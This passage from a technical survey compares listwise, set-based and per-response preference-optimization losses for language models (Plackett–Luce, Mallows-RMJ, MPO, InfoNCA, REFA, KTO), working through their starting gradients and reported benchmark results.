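$$w(x) \Big[ \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} (n-i)\, \sigma(\hat{r}_{i+1} - \hat{r}_i) + \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} \sigma(\hat{r}_j - \hat{r}_k) \Big]$$

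where the weight $w(x) = -\log \phi(x)$ is larger for prompts on which preferences are clearer. The starting push works out as $w(n-1)/4$ on the best response and $-w/4$ on each of the others, whatever the value of $k$. The second-best response, for example, loses $n-1$ units to the best one and gains $n-2$ from those below it. Adding more ranks to this loss changes only what happens later in training.

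Tang and Feng sampled five responses per UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them with a Skywork reward model. GPT-4.1-mini judged both benchmarks.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 1.5 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% | 11.5 |
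| Plackett–Luce, best only | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% | 3.5 |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 3.5 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best against worst | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% | 1.5 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best only | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% | 3.5 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 3.5 |

The best method beats DPO by almost 13 points in raw win rate but by only 0.7 points in length-controlled win rate, which suggests that its answers were longer. SimPO, which trains on single pairs, had the highest length-controlled win rate at 44.2%. Most of the raw gain also appears when Mallows-RMJ trains on a single pair, so the gain comes more from the form of the loss than from the ranking. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on Arena-Hard, the top-two version scored 25.8% and DPO scored 25.9%.

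Results for other models were mixed. Compared with DPO, training with the top-two Mallows-RMJ loss gave a length-controlled win rate 6.3 points higher for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 2.4 points lower for Gemma-2-9B.

Tang and Feng got a poor result from training on all pairs, but Zhao and colleagues found a large gain. This may be because Zhao and colleagues averaged over each prompt's pairs within one loss, while Tang and Feng describe an expansion that greatly enlarged the dataset. If the seven pairs from each prompt were separate training examples, the policy trained on the best response four times per pass through the data, much as InstructGPT's reward model trained repeatedly on the same responses and overfitted.

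### A divergence-based method

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, published in October 2026, build two distributions from each ranking, one that favours high-ranked responses and one that favours low-ranked ones. Training estimates the divergence between them, a measure of how different two distributions are. With the measure called reverse KL, the loss is

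$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \rho_i \Big[ e^{-\hat{r}_i} + \sum_{j=i+1}^{n} q_{j \mid i}\, \hat{r}_j \Big]$$

The weight $\rho_i$, proportional to $n-i$, is the share of rank $i$ in the preferred distribution. The weight $q_{j \mid i}$, proportional to $j-i$, decides which lower-ranked responses go into the other one. The starting push on a response is its total preferred weight minus its total dispreferred weight. For five responses:

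| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred weight | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Dispreferred weight | 0 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Starting push | +0.40 | +0.26 | +0.07 | −0.19 | −0.54 |

With eight responses, these weights push the first four up and leave the fifth almost unchanged, so a list with only one acceptable response causes much the same problem as it does under Plackett–Luce. Developers can, however, make the best response the only preferred one by putting all of $\rho$ on the first rank.

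Haldar and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights and a sufficiently flexible policy, a better response never has a lower implicit reward than a worse one at the optimum, though the two rewards can be equal. Under total variation, the other divergence they recommend, the ideal reward depends only on whether a response is more common in the preferred distribution or the dispreferred one. In theory, training with total variation therefore separates responses into two groups without ranking the responses within each group.

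Five models or settings of differing strength generated answers to each of 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and a Skywork reward model ranked the answers. The researchers then trained base models that had not been instruction-tuned. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini preferred a trained model's answer to its base model's answer, and these rates are not adjusted for length.

| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
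|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |
| Mallows-RMJ | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| Reverse KL | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| Total variation | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |

An untuned base model is easy to beat, and these figures don't show how the methods would do on a model that already follows instructions. The benefit also depends on which divergence is used. In a test on Qwen 0.5B, the rank correlation between the policy's ordering and the reward model's was 0.16 with reverse KL and 0.15 with total variation. The other four divergences gave 0.09 to 0.10, below Plackett–Luce's 0.11.

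A loss can improve the ordering of the whole list without making the policy better at picking the best response. On Qwen 7B, the total variation loss raised the rank correlation from 0.44 to 0.49, more than any other loss, but the policy then identified the best of five responses slightly less often than before training (28.4% against 29.3%). Plackett–Luce did best on that measure, with 30.5%. For an assistant that gives one answer, picking the best response is arguably more relevant than ordering the whole list.

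### Costs, ties and noisy ranks

A full ranking takes more work to produce than a single pair. If a model scores each response separately, eight responses need eight calls. The ranking model that Liu and colleagues used compares two responses at a time, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list size and reaches 28 for eight responses.

Training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of responses. Training took Tang and Feng 3.5 hours with five responses per prompt and 1.5 hours with two, and ranking more of the five did not add to the time. The choice of listwise loss makes little difference to time or memory. Zhou and colleagues measured several methods on lists of eight, and each took 0.25 to 0.33 seconds to compute the loss and used 21 to 26 GB of memory.

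Ties are common when judges use coarse scales, and they affect the losses differently. Plackett–Luce has to put tied responses in an arbitrary order, and the starting pushes on ranks $k$ and $k+1$ differ by $1/(n-k)$. In a list of eight, this difference grows from 0.14 at the top to 1 at the bottom, so two responses tied for last place get pushes of −0.72 and −1.72 even though they were judged equally bad. LiPO-λ forms no pair from tied responses, and swapping them leaves NDCG unchanged. A top-$k$ loss ignores ties below its cut-off but has to break a tie that falls across it.

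The objectives also differ in how they treat errors in the middle ranks, where scores are often close. LiPO-λ and the NDCG losses give these errors little weight because the gains are similar. Plackett–Luce ignores the size of the gap, so a mistaken order counts as much as a correct one. Mallows-RMJ also ignores it, but its gradient shrinks when the policy strongly disagrees with the recorded order, whereas DPO's gradient is largest in that case. The smaller gradient limits the damage from a wrong label but also slows correction when the policy is wrong.

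There is little direct evidence on noisy middle ranks. Tang and Feng extended the Mallows-RMJ ranking of five responses from the top two to the top three and then the top four, which is equivalent to a full ranking. The length-controlled win rate fell from 42.0% to 41.1% and then 39.9%. They suggest that the lower ranks add noise, but Arena-Hard scores stayed between 37.2% and 37.7%. Haldar and colleagues avoided the problem by filtering. Of their 3,854 complete rankings, 11.5% contained an exact tie, and they kept only the 2,279 in which each pair of neighbouring responses differed by at least 0.5 reward points. Their comparison of losses therefore applies only to lists with a clear order.

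## Objectives that compare a preferred set with a dispreferred set

When scores are too coarse or noisy to support a full ranking, a loss can use only two labels, preferred and dispreferred. Such a loss does not rank responses within each set, and the sizes of the two sets affect both the size of an update and how it is divided among the responses.

### The Multi-Preference Optimization loss

Multi-Preference Optimization, or MPO, is the loss that Gupta and colleagues propose for this kind of data. It extends the Bradley–Terry model from two responses to two sets. Suppose a judge picks one of all the responses to a prompt, and each response's chance is proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its reward. The chance that the pick comes from the preferred set is that set's share of the total. Substituting implicit rewards and taking the negative logarithm gives

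$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = -\log \frac{A}{A + B}, \qquad A = \sum_{i \in Y^+} e^{\hat{r}_i}, \quad B = \sum_{j \in Y^-} e^{\hat{r}_j}$$

where $Y^+$ is the preferred set and $Y^-$ the dispreferred set. The loss also equals $-\log \sigma(\log A - \log B)$, so it is DPO with $\log A$ and $\log B$ in place of the two implicit rewards. With one response in each set, it is exactly DPO.

At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero and every exponential is 1. With $a$ preferred and $b$ dispreferred responses, $A = a$ and $B = b$, so the starting loss is $\log\frac{a+b}{a}$. Differentiating gives the starting pushes:

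$$+\frac{b}{a(a+b)} \;\text{ for each preferred response,} \qquad -\frac{1}{a+b} \;\text{ for each dispreferred response.}$$

The total push is $b/(a+b)$ in each direction, which is the dispreferred share of the responses.

| Ratio | Starting loss | Total push each way | Each preferred | Each dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | +0.500 | −0.500 |
| 3:5 | 0.981 | 0.625 | +0.208 | −0.125 |
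| 1:7 | 2.079 | 0.875 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 7:1 | 0.134 | 0.125 | +0.018 | −0.125 |

In a list of eight responses, each dispreferred response gets a push of −0.125, whatever the ratio of preferred to dispreferred responses. The ratio changes the total push and the number of preferred responses that share the upward half. At 1:7, the single preferred response gets seven times as large a push as each dispreferred one. An average over pairs has the same sevenfold difference at 1:7, but its total push is one half at every ratio.

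At 1:7, $\log A - \log B$ starts at about −1.95, so by the equivalence with DPO, MPO treats the prompt like a DPO pair that the policy already ranks in the wrong order by a margin of 1.95. At 7:1, the difference starts at about +1.95, and MPO treats the prompt as nearly solved before training begins.

Hard prompts therefore weigh more than easy ones. Suppose each of $n$ responses passes a check independently with probability $p$, passes are preferred, and prompts with no pass drop out. The expected total push is then

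$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

For eight responses, this comes to 0.29 at a pass rate of 5%, 0.63 at 20%, 0.50 at 50% and 0.20 at 80%. It peaks near 26%. A prompt that the model passes 20% of the time therefore has about three times the weight of one it passes 80% of the time. Averaging over pairs weights the two prompts equally.

### How the pushes change during training

Once the implicit rewards differ, the push on preferred response $i$ and the push on dispreferred response $j$ become

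$$+\frac{e^{\hat{r}_i}}{A} \cdot \frac{B}{A+B} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{e^{\hat{r}_j}}{A+B}$$

Within each set, a response's share of the push up or down is proportional to $e^{\hat{r}}$. In the dispreferred set this corrects errors, because the response whose probability has wrongly risen most gets the strongest push down. In the preferred set it reinforces any existing lead, because the response whose probability has risen most gets the strongest push up. These rises are measured relative to the reference model, so a response that was unlikely from the beginning has no handicap at the first step.

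Suppose two preferred responses have implicit rewards of 5 and 0, and two dispreferred responses both have 0. MPO's total upward push on the preferred responses is only 0.013, and its push on the second one is less than 0.0001. The loss is nearly zero even though the second preferred response has the same implicit reward as the two dispreferred ones. DPO averaged over the four pairs would still push that response up by 0.25, because it computes a separate loss for each pair.

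How often training reaches such a state depends on $\beta$, which Gupta and colleagues mostly set to 0.01. At that value, one preferred response gets twice the push of another only when its log-probability has risen by about 69 more than the other's. For a 300-token response, this means each token's probability has grown by an extra factor of about 1.26 on average. The difference in push probably matters little early in training and more in long runs or with a larger $\beta$.

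Like DPO, MPO allows the probabilities of the preferred responses to fall as long as those of the dispreferred responses fall faster. Gupta and colleagues prove that the loss reaches a stationary point only when the probabilities of the dispreferred responses approach zero, but this result does not guarantee a minimum probability for the preferred ones.

Another of their theorems is that a model's bias on some attribute, such as length, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ when each prompt has $k$ preferred responses. This result is weaker than it may seem, because the proof assumes that the trained model reproduces the average of those responses, which MPO's loss does not force it to do. Under that assumption, the result is the ordinary sampling error of a mean. The proof also does not use the dispreferred responses.

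### What the MPO experiments found

Gupta and colleagues first fine-tuned the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on conversations and then trained them on UltraFeedback, which has four scored responses per prompt. MPO split the four responses into preferred and dispreferred sets at their mean score. The one-against-all version counted only the best response as preferred, which gives one preferred response for every three dispreferred. The table shows length-controlled win rates and results on Arena-Hard.

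| Loss | Mistral, win rate | Llama, win rate | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 16.6% | 16.9% | 12.7% | 18.5% |
| DPO, all pairs | 14.9% | 16.3% | 8.8% | 13.7% |
| MPO, one against all | 15.2% | 17.3% | 10.1% | 15.9% |
| MPO, full sets | 18.4% | 18.4% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| MPO, weighted by score | 20.3% | 20.1% | 12.8% | 18.5% |

Comparing full sets beats comparing one against all in every column. Its lead over plain DPO, 1.8 points for Mistral and 1.5 for Llama, is less certain, because the standard errors that Gupta and colleagues report for their instruction-tuned models are about 1.4 points. On Arena-Hard, the two losses score almost the same. The DPO baseline is also uncertain. The SimPO paper reported 18.2% for DPO on the same Llama model, which would reduce MPO's lead on that model to 0.2 points.

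In a second experiment, the instruction-tuned models wrote five responses per prompt, and a Skywork reward model scored them. The top two formed the preferred set and the bottom two the dispreferred set. MPO reached 49.0% with Llama, against 40.3% for DPO, and 28.2% with Mistral, against 26.8%. The lead with Llama is much larger than in the first experiment, but it can't come from better handling of imbalance, because the sets were the same size. Gupta and colleagues also took the DPO figures from the SimPO paper instead of training DPO on their own scored responses. That paper's other DPO figure for this Llama model is 48.2%, almost as high as MPO's. Xiao, Ye and colleagues compared their results with that higher figure.

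Over three rounds of fresh sampling and training, MPO raised Llama's score from 44.6% to 53.8%. SPPO, an earlier iterative method, went from 31.7% to 38.8%, again according to its own paper.

In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MPO improved steadily as the number of responses per prompt rose from two to eight. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the additional mediocre responses. But sampling more responses also makes the best one better and the worst one worse, which helps even a method that ignores the responses in between. Xiao, Ye and colleagues found that DPO trained on only the best and worst responses gained 13 points when the number of samples rose from two to five.

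A comparison with less data is more informative about the value of full sets. With Mistral, MPO on 25% of the training data had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on 50%. Both used the same number of responses, because MPO used four per prompt and DPO used two. For a fixed number of responses, then, having more per prompt seems to have been better than having more prompts. Tülu 3 concluded that new prompts helped more than extra pairs, but it made those pairs from existing responses, which may be a less effective way to use the responses than comparing full sets.

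### Whether the comparison isolates imbalance

Switching from one against all to full sets changes the ratio of preferred to dispreferred responses, but it can also change whether a response is pushed up or down. For four responses with scores of 9, 8, 3 and 2, one against all gives starting pushes of +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Splitting at the mean of 5.5 gives +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, so the response that scored 8 is pushed up instead of down.

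Both rules push the two poor responses down. The 8 is now pushed up instead of down, and the 9 shares the upward push with it. If the 8 is a good answer, one against all trains the policy away from it, and this alone could explain a lower win rate. With scores of 9, 4, 3 and 2, both rules give the same labels and the same 1:3 ratio. All of the difference between the two methods must therefore come from prompts where the rules place at least one response in different sets.

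An experiment on imbalance would have to keep the labels fixed. It could keep the same preferred response and vary the number of clearly bad ones, or keep all the responses and change only the relative weight of the two sets.

### Weighting responses by their scores

MPO treats a response that barely clears the mean like one far above it. The weighted variant multiplies each exponential by a factor that depends on the score $S_i$:

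$$w_i = e^{\,c\,|S_i - \bar{S}|}$$

Here $\bar{S}$ is the prompt's mean score and $c > 0$ sets the strength of the weighting. Responses far from the mean, whether good or bad, get more weight within their set. Gupta and colleagues use this absolute deviation in their main text and code, but their appendix uses the signed one, $S_i - \bar{S}$. The signed deviation gives very bad responses less weight instead of more, as the invented record shows with $c = 0.1$.

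| Score | No weighting | Absolute deviation | Signed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.208 | +0.232 | +0.199 |
| 8 | +0.208 | +0.210 | +0.180 |
| 5 | +0.208 | +0.155 | +0.133 |
| 4 (each) | −0.125 | −0.105 | −0.115 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −0.116 | −0.104 |
| 2 | −0.125 | −0.128 | −0.094 |
| 1 | −0.125 | −0.142 | −0.085 |

Signed deviations push the worst response down the least, although the method's stated aim is to train hardest against it. Absolute deviations push it down the most, as intended. They also reduce the effect of scoring errors near the cut-off, because a response placed on the wrong side there has less influence.

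The value $c = 0.1$ corresponds to the best settings in the published code, where one point of deviation multiplies a response's weight by about 1.1. Stronger weighting lowered Mistral's win rate from 20.3% to 14.4%, with a setting that would make the factor about 2.7 per point at the same $\beta$. Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to compressed score differences, but their code divides the scores by this setting, so a smaller value stretches the differences.

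Weighting improved the length-controlled win rate in all four comparisons, by 1.9 and 1.7 points on the base models and by 1.3 and 3.1 on the instruction-tuned ones. With standard errors of about 1.4 points, no single gain is conclusive, but their consistent direction is some evidence that weighting helps. The labels and the number of responses stayed the same, so the gains come mainly from changing how strongly training pushes each response's probability up or down relative to the others.

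### One preferred response against many

Recommendation systems supply the most extreme ratios. When a language model recommends films or products, the prompt is a user's history, the preferred "response" is the item the user chose next, and any other item in the catalogue can serve as a dispreferred one. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024) introduced Softmax-DPO for this setting. Its loss, as *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) writes it out, applies $-\log\sigma$ to the logarithm of

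$$\frac{e^{\hat{r}_w}}{\sum_{j \in Y^-} e^{\hat{r}_j}}$$

where $\hat{r}_w$ is the implicit reward of the preferred item. Since $\sigma(\log(A/B)) = A/(A+B)$, this is MPO with a single preferred response. It is also the Plackett–Luce loss cut off after its first choice.

Softmax-DPO beat both traditional and language-model-based recommenders on three datasets. Each dispreferred item's push is proportional to $e^{\hat{r}_j}$, so the loss concentrates on "hard" items, the ones the policy still rates highly. The experiments used at most 15 dispreferred items per prompt to save time and computation. With 15, the preferred item starts with a push of +0.94 and each dispreferred item with −0.06.

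*DynamicPO* (2026) reports that recommendation quality falls once the dispreferred set grows beyond a certain size, even though the training loss keeps going down. Quality fell early and sharply with DMPO, a loss for several dispreferred items, and later and more mildly with MPPO, another such loss. The proposed explanation is that many easy items outweigh the few near the boundary between preferred and dispreferred, from which the model could still learn.

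This could happen with the softmax formula even though it gives harder items more weight. Suppose one dispreferred item has an implicit reward of 0 and 100 others have −3. Each easy item has only 5% of the hard item's weight, but together the easy items receive 83% of the downward push. The same might happen for a prompt with a hundred sampled answers, most of them plainly wrong. It is less likely in a list of eight answers from one model, which tend to be close in quality.

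### Matching a distribution built from scores

InfoNCA, the listwise loss in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, does without a division into sets. It turns the scores into a target distribution over the $n$ responses and trains the policy's implicit rewards to match it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i \log \frac{e^{\hat{r}_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\hat{r}_j}}, \qquad t_i = \frac{e^{S_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{S_j/\alpha}}$$

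The temperature $\alpha$ controls how sharply the target favours the best scores. The formula's derivation assumes that one response was drawn from the ideal policy and the other $n-1$ from the reference model. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{S/\alpha}$, so the probability that response $i$ came from the ideal policy is exactly $t_i$. UltraFeedback's responses came from a pool of other models, so the derivation only loosely justifies the method on that dataset.

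The push on a response is its target minus its current share. Every share starts at $1/n$, and the table gives the starting pushes for the invented record.

| Score | $\alpha$ near 0 | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.875 | +0.588 | +0.141 |
| 8 | −0.125 | +0.137 | +0.093 |
| 5 | −0.125 | −0.112 | −0.005 |
| 4 (each) | −0.125 | −0.120 | −0.027 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −0.123 | −0.045 |
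| 2 | −0.125 | −0.124 | −0.059 |
| 1 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.071 |

As the temperature $\alpha$ approaches zero, InfoNCA becomes the one-against-all loss, and with only two responses it becomes DPO. At higher temperatures, which responses the loss pushes up depends on their scores. If seven of eight responses are equally good and one is terrible, the loss pushes all seven up slightly, and no one has to choose a cut-off.

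Unlike MPO, InfoNCA also sets a target for the gap between implicit rewards. Its loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of any two responses differ by $(S_i - S_j)/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, the response scored 9 should end up one unit above the response scored 8, and a larger gap would raise the loss. This target is useful if the scores are accurate. If a judge's 9 and 8 differ only by noise, InfoNCA trains the policy to reproduce the difference, while MPO ignores it as long as both responses are on the same side of the mean.

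Gupta and colleagues object that training ends at a poor point, because the policy's final probabilities depend on the reference model as well as the target. This is true, but the objective behind DPO has the same property.

Results conflict on which loss is better. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment*, Mistral-7B scored 7.63 on MT-Bench when trained with InfoNCA and 7.34 with DPO, and 56.9% of the time a judge preferred InfoNCA's answers to DPO's. DPO did about as well as InfoNCA in the judge's comparisons when it paired the best response with each of the other three. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, InfoNCA had length-controlled win rates of 14.8% on Mistral and 15.9% on Llama, below DPO on both. In each paper, the proposed loss beat plain DPO. The papers also used different benchmarks, and neither of the measures that favoured InfoNCA adjusts for length.

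### Losses without a reference model

Storing and running a reference model takes memory and time, so some methods drop it. They replace the implicit reward with the policy's log-probability, which introduces a problem with response length. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in two stages.

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses have lower values. Suppose two preferred responses average −1 per token, one with 100 tokens and the other with 110. The shorter one is about 22,000 times as likely. A set-based loss with $\beta = 1$ divides the upward gradient among the preferred responses in proportion to their probability, so nearly all of it would go to the shorter one, and the policy would learn to write short answers. A reference model prevents this at the start of training because every implicit reward is then zero,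 regardless of length.

The usual remedy, which SimPO also uses, is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. This removes the simple advantage of short responses, but the score still depends on length. On UltraFeedback, the average log-probability under both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B tended to be higher for longer responses, probably because the earlier text narrows down what comes next. Gupta and colleagues argue that a policy could exploit this by shortening dispreferred responses, which would lower their scores and reduce the loss without improving content.

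The proof in *REFA* differentiates the loss with respect to response length, but the dispreferred responses are fixed text, and training can only change token probabilities. Training could lower the score of a long dispreferred response by making the end-of-sequence token, which marks where a response stops, more likely at points where that response continues. This could plausibly make the model's answers stop too soon, but the proof doesn't establish that training works this way.

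Their remedy adds a penalty on stopping:

$$\mathcal{R} = \lambda \sum_{y \in Y^+ \cup Y^-} P_\theta(\text{end at } |y|)\,\cdot\,(L_{\max} - |y|)$$

Here, $|y|$ is the length of response $y$, $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest response to the same prompt, $P_\theta(\text{end at } |y|)$ is the probability that the policy stops where $y$ stops, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For responses of 100, 250 and 400 tokens, the penalty is proportional to 300, 150 and 0, respectively. It applies to both preferred and dispreferred responses, so it also discourages the policy from stopping where a good short answer stopped.

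In tests with Mistral, increasing the penalty's weight $\lambda$ made answers longer, and win rates were best at a moderate value of 0.00005. This is only indirect evidence for the shortcut, because longer answers would also help a policy that wrote too briefly for some other reason. One variant instead shortened answers by rewarding the policy for stopping where the training responses stop. Another steers answers toward a fixed token budget. For both variants, the length-controlled win rate was highest at a moderate strength.

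The main loss, apart from this penalty, has the same form as MPO's but uses average log-probabilities and gives the dispreferred set an extra weight $\gamma$:

$$-\log \frac{A}{A + \gamma B}$$

The table compares length-controlled win rates. The base models used UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt, and the instruction-tuned models used their own responses. The SimPO figures come from earlier work.

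| Loss | Mistral base | Llama base | Mistral instruct | Llama instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, one pair | 21.5% | 22.0% | 32.1% | 44.7% |
| InfoNCA without a reference model | 20.4% | 22.8% | 30.2% | 42.8% |
| REFA, one against all | 20.4% | 25.5% | 33.1% | 49.6% |
| REFA, full sets | 22.8% | 25.6% | 32.5% | 49.7% |

Full sets clearly outperformed one against all only on the Mistral base model. On the other three models, the two methods scored within a point of each other, with standard errors of about 1.5 points on the instruction-tuned models. One against all marks the second-best response as dispreferred and skews the ratio of preferred to dispreferred responses, but this did no measurable harm on those three models, so its weaker results in the MPO experiments may not generalize.

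By dropping the reference model, REFA reduced training time from MPO's 4 hours 50 minutes to 4 hours 1 minute, and peak memory from 79 to 71 GB. It didn't clearly improve the final policy. After three rounds of sampling and training with Llama, REFA had a higher raw win rate than MPO (60.3% vs. 57.7%) but a lower length-adjusted one (52.2% vs. 53.8%).

Varying the weight $\gamma$ comes closer to a direct test of imbalance than any of these comparisons, because it changes the balance between the two sets without moving a response from one to the other. If all scores start out equal, the total push is $\gamma b/(a + \gamma b)$. With two responses on each side and $\gamma = 4$, the push is 0.8, the same as for an unweighted ratio of 1:4. Gupta and colleagues chose this value of $\gamma$ for full sets on the instruction-tuned models. On the Mistral base model, the length-controlled win rate rose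 until $\gamma$ reached 3 and then fell slightly, while the raw win rate fell beyond 3. Some extra weight on the dispreferred side therefore seems to have helped. Setting $\gamma$ to $a/b$ for each prompt would hold the starting push at one half whatever the ratio, but REFA uses a single value for all prompts.

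## Objectives that judge each response separately

A loss that judges each response separately requires only a good or bad label per response, such as a user's thumbs up or down, so developers can use prompts whose responses are all good or all bad. But such a loss doesn't automatically balance raising the probability of good responses against lowering the probability of bad ones, so the ratio of good to bad responses directly affects training.

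### How KTO values a response

The best-known objective of this kind is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. For the median participant in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, a loss weighed 2.25 times as much.

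In KTO, the outcome is a response's implicit reward $\hat{r}$, and the reference point $z$ is the average implicit reward of the responses that the policy itself would write. The value of a response is

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(\hat{r} - z) & \text{if it is preferred} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(z - \hat{r}) & \text{if it is dispreferred} \end{cases}$$

and its loss is $\lambda_D - v$ or $\lambda_U - v$. The two class weights, $\lambda_D$ for preferred ("desirable") responses and $\lambda_U$ for dispreferred ("undesirable") ones, are both 1 by default. The logistic function $\sigma$ replaces the power curve of the original theory, which is numerically unstable in training.

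Computing $z$ exactly would mean sampling from the policy at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. No gradient flows through $z$, but $z$ still affects how much each response counts. If the policy makes all text in a certain style more likely, the mismatched responses gain probability too, $z$ rises, and a preferred response in that style gains little value. Fixing $z$ at zero lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 4.0 points on school mathematics problems and by 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

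### Starting pushes at 1:7

With $u = \hat{r} - z$, the push on a response has size

$$\lambda\,\sigma(u)\,\big(1 - \sigma(u)\big)$$

upward for a preferred response and downward for a dispreferred one, where $\lambda$ is the weight of its class. At the start of training, $\hat{r}$ and $z$ are both zero, so the push is $\lambda/4$. The table adds up the starting pushes for a prompt with eight responses.

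| Ratio | $\lambda_D$ | $\lambda_U$ | Each preferred | Each dispreferred | Total up | Total down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:7 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 1:7 | 7 | 1 | +1.75 | −0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 7:1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 7:1 | 1 | 7 | +0.25 | −1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

When each prompt has one preferred and seven dispreferred responses, all weighted equally, the total push down is seven times the total push up. Giving preferred responses a weight of 7 makes the totals equal. The preferred response then gets seven times as large a push as each dispreferred one, as it does when DPO pairs it with all seven.

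Class weights, however, apply to the whole dataset, so they don't balance each prompt. Suppose half of the prompts are hard, with a 1:7 ratio of good to bad responses, and the other half are easy, with a 7:1 ratio. The dataset has equal numbers of good and bad responses, so both weights stay at 1, but the pushes add up to −1.5 on each hard prompt and +1.5 on each easy one. In a pairwise loss, the pushes cancel within every prompt, and centring the scores within a prompt has the same effect.

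### The recommended weights

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of preferred and dispreferred responses. At 1:7, with $\lambda_U = 1$, this gives a weight of 7 to 10.5 on preferred responses. For the NADA dataset, the range would be about 2.3 to 3.4. Equal totals are therefore the lower end of the range, and the rest of it favours preferred responses. This is the opposite of the loss aversion that inspired the method. The researchers' explanation is that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalize bad ones, and they suggest that the reverse weighting may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

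The range comes from experiments, and the best ratio within it depends on the data. On imbalanced samples from three datasets, including Anthropic's dialogue data, a ratio of 4:3 after weighting worked best, whichever kind of response was in the minority. On UltraFeedback, 1:1 worked best.

In one test, they trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B on binarized UltraFeedback, which is balanced, and varied only the weight $\lambda_D$.

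| Weight on preferred responses | School mathematics | BIG-Bench Hard | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.0 | 46.3 | 30.1 |
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

Unequal weight alone can clearly do harm. Halving the weight on preferred responses left the model far below its starting score on BIG-Bench Hard, and doubling it lowered the mathematics score by more than 10 points. Even a factor of 1.33, which is inside the recommended range, lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 7 points. The smaller differences may be noise. The mathematics scores are all multiples of half a point, so the test probably used 200 problems, which would give a standard error of about 3.5 points.

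### What class weights can't correct

Class weights set the balance at the start, but the push on each response changes during training. KTO's push is largest when a response's implicit reward equals the reference point, and it shrinks as the reward moves away in either direction. If a preferred response's reward falls to 4 below the reference point, the push drops from 0.25 to about 0.018. A class weight of 7 raises that to only 0.12, half of what an unweighted response gets at the start. DPO, by contrast, pushes hardest on pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order.

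KTO largely ignores a preferred response with a very low implicit reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage, because such a response may be mislabelled. They acknowledge that KTO can also ignore examples that are hard but correct, and suggest a smaller $\beta$ and more passes over the data to compensate.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, see a weakness in the same property. When they trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dialogue data with KTO, the average answer length grew from 113.6 to 235.6 and the win rate fell by 6.64%. They suspect that early updates lowered the probabilities of preferred responses that came later in the data, so that KTO hardly raised those probabilities when training reached those responses. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, a large surplus of dispreferred responses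 could make the problem worse, since more downward updates would come before each preferred response.

The reference point $z$ also affects the balance between preferred and dispreferred responses. It rises above zero as the policy moves away from the reference model. At $z = 1$, a preferred response with an implicit reward of 1 gets the maximum push of 0.25, while a dispreferred response with an implicit reward of −1 gets only 0.105.

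### The 2024 test with preferred responses removed

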